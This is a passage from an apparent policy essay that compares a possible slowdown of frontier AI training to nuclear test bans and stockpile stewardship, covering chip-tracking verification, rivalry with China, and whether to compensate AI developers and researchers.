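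Investors may tolerate mild restraint. Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning of 30 November, when Amodei announced the waiting period and explained the delay in training, according to The Straits Times. This is very weak evidence, because other news also moves shares and the delay was short. The company's structure may protect restraint better. Seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share, and a trust elects most of the board, so Anthropic's leaders could accept a limit that ordinary shareholders disliked, or refuse one that shareholders wanted.

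Paying researchers would be much cheaper than compensating companies. Salaries of $1 million a year for a thousand people would cost $1 billion, less than a third of what the government spent in 2026 on the research that replaced nuclear tests. The researchers would also need chips, which could cost far more. Many AI researchers own shares in their employers, which no weapons designer did, so a government job might not make up for the money they would lose under a limit. But public laboratories for safety research and evaluation could employ experts who have no commercial interest in the next model. Stewardship's critics never achieved similar independence for weapons scientists.

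### Rivals and hidden training

The argument about China closely resembles the old arguments about Soviet cheating. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might hold for a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up. The partial test ban could work for years without France or China because their tests did not cancel its benefits to everyone else, but a dangerous AI system could do damage from a country that had never joined an agreement.

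Governments have shown little interest in a slowdown so far. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal because "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. As Isidor Rabi told Eisenhower in 1957, a leading country can gain from freezing a race. This gave Washington a good reason to want a test ban, but it would also give Beijing a good reason to distrust an AI slowdown. The two governments have at least agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

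Verification would be harder than for nuclear tests in most respects. An underground explosion shakes the earth, and monitors in other countries can record it without anyone's permission. A training run uses a lot of electricity and thousands of chips, which a satellite or an informer might notice, but from outside it looks much like a data center serving customers. Schwab therefore describes AI as lacking "adequate physical inspectability". Scher and colleagues would rely on control of the chips, which only a few factories can make:

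1. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, using supply records, power consumption, informers and inspections.
2. Officials would track new chips from the factory.
3. Inspectors would watch how owners used the chips in monitored facilities.
4. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, anywhere else. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limit of 16 chips is based on how fast the chips run. If each one does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations. Anyone cheating would have to hide many more chips to finish sooner. The rule would also affect universities and ordinary businesses, which test bans hardly affected.

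A fixed limit on training compute would permit models that are more dangerous each year, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. Seismic monitoring did not have this weakness, because the physics of explosions stayed the same and Teller's muffled explosions became harder to hide as monitors improved. For AI, inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit or stop research into more efficient training, and that research leaves far fewer traces than a large data center.

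These plans would give some of the affected organizations new work. Intelligence agencies would locate chips, and engineers would design tamper-resistant devices to report how owners used the chips. A military program that lost its largest models might gain a monitoring mission.

### For and against paying the developers

The strongest argument for a stewardship bargain is that governments need the experts on their side. Senators would want advice from AI researchers, and inspectors would need skills that few people outside the companies have. If a ban left these experts without other work, some would take their skills to countries that had not joined. The substitute work can also become a reason to keep the ban. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* argues that the United States has no need to test because its large investments in stewardship already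 ensure that its warheads are ready.

Mowshowitz reads the July letter as evidence that support among AI experts is wider than many people thought, which makes buying their consent look less urgent. Over a thousand employees signed without any promise of money, and the main developers endorsed the request. But the signers agreed only to prepare tools, and a treaty that stopped their employers' next models would be a much harder test of their support.

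The objection to such a bargain is that the funding preserves whatever an organization would need to resume the work it gave up. The weapons laboratories kept their designers, their secrets and a duty to stay ready to test, and Congress now also pays for research on novel weapons. Yet no director is publicly known to have asked for a test under stewardship, so keeping the skills did not by itself create a lobby for resuming tests.

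AI developers would probably be more tempted to resume large training runs than the weapons laboratories were to resume testing. The laboratories had no paying customers waiting for the next test, while AI companies and their investors could expect large profits from the next model. Developers could also resume much faster, because the government allows two to three years to prepare a nuclear test, while a developer that kept its staff, chips and safety program could begin a large training run within weeks of a treaty ending. A bargain that paid for safety research inside the same companies would keep the staff, chips and safety program together.

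Spreading the work over separate public laboratories would slow a return, but it would also weaken the companies' reason to consent. Fist and Khan suggest that the government start now with measures that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated. Developing inspection methods and training independent evaluators would fit that description. Neither would require developers to give up a model first, and both would make developers' claims easier to judge if a government decided to seek a limit.
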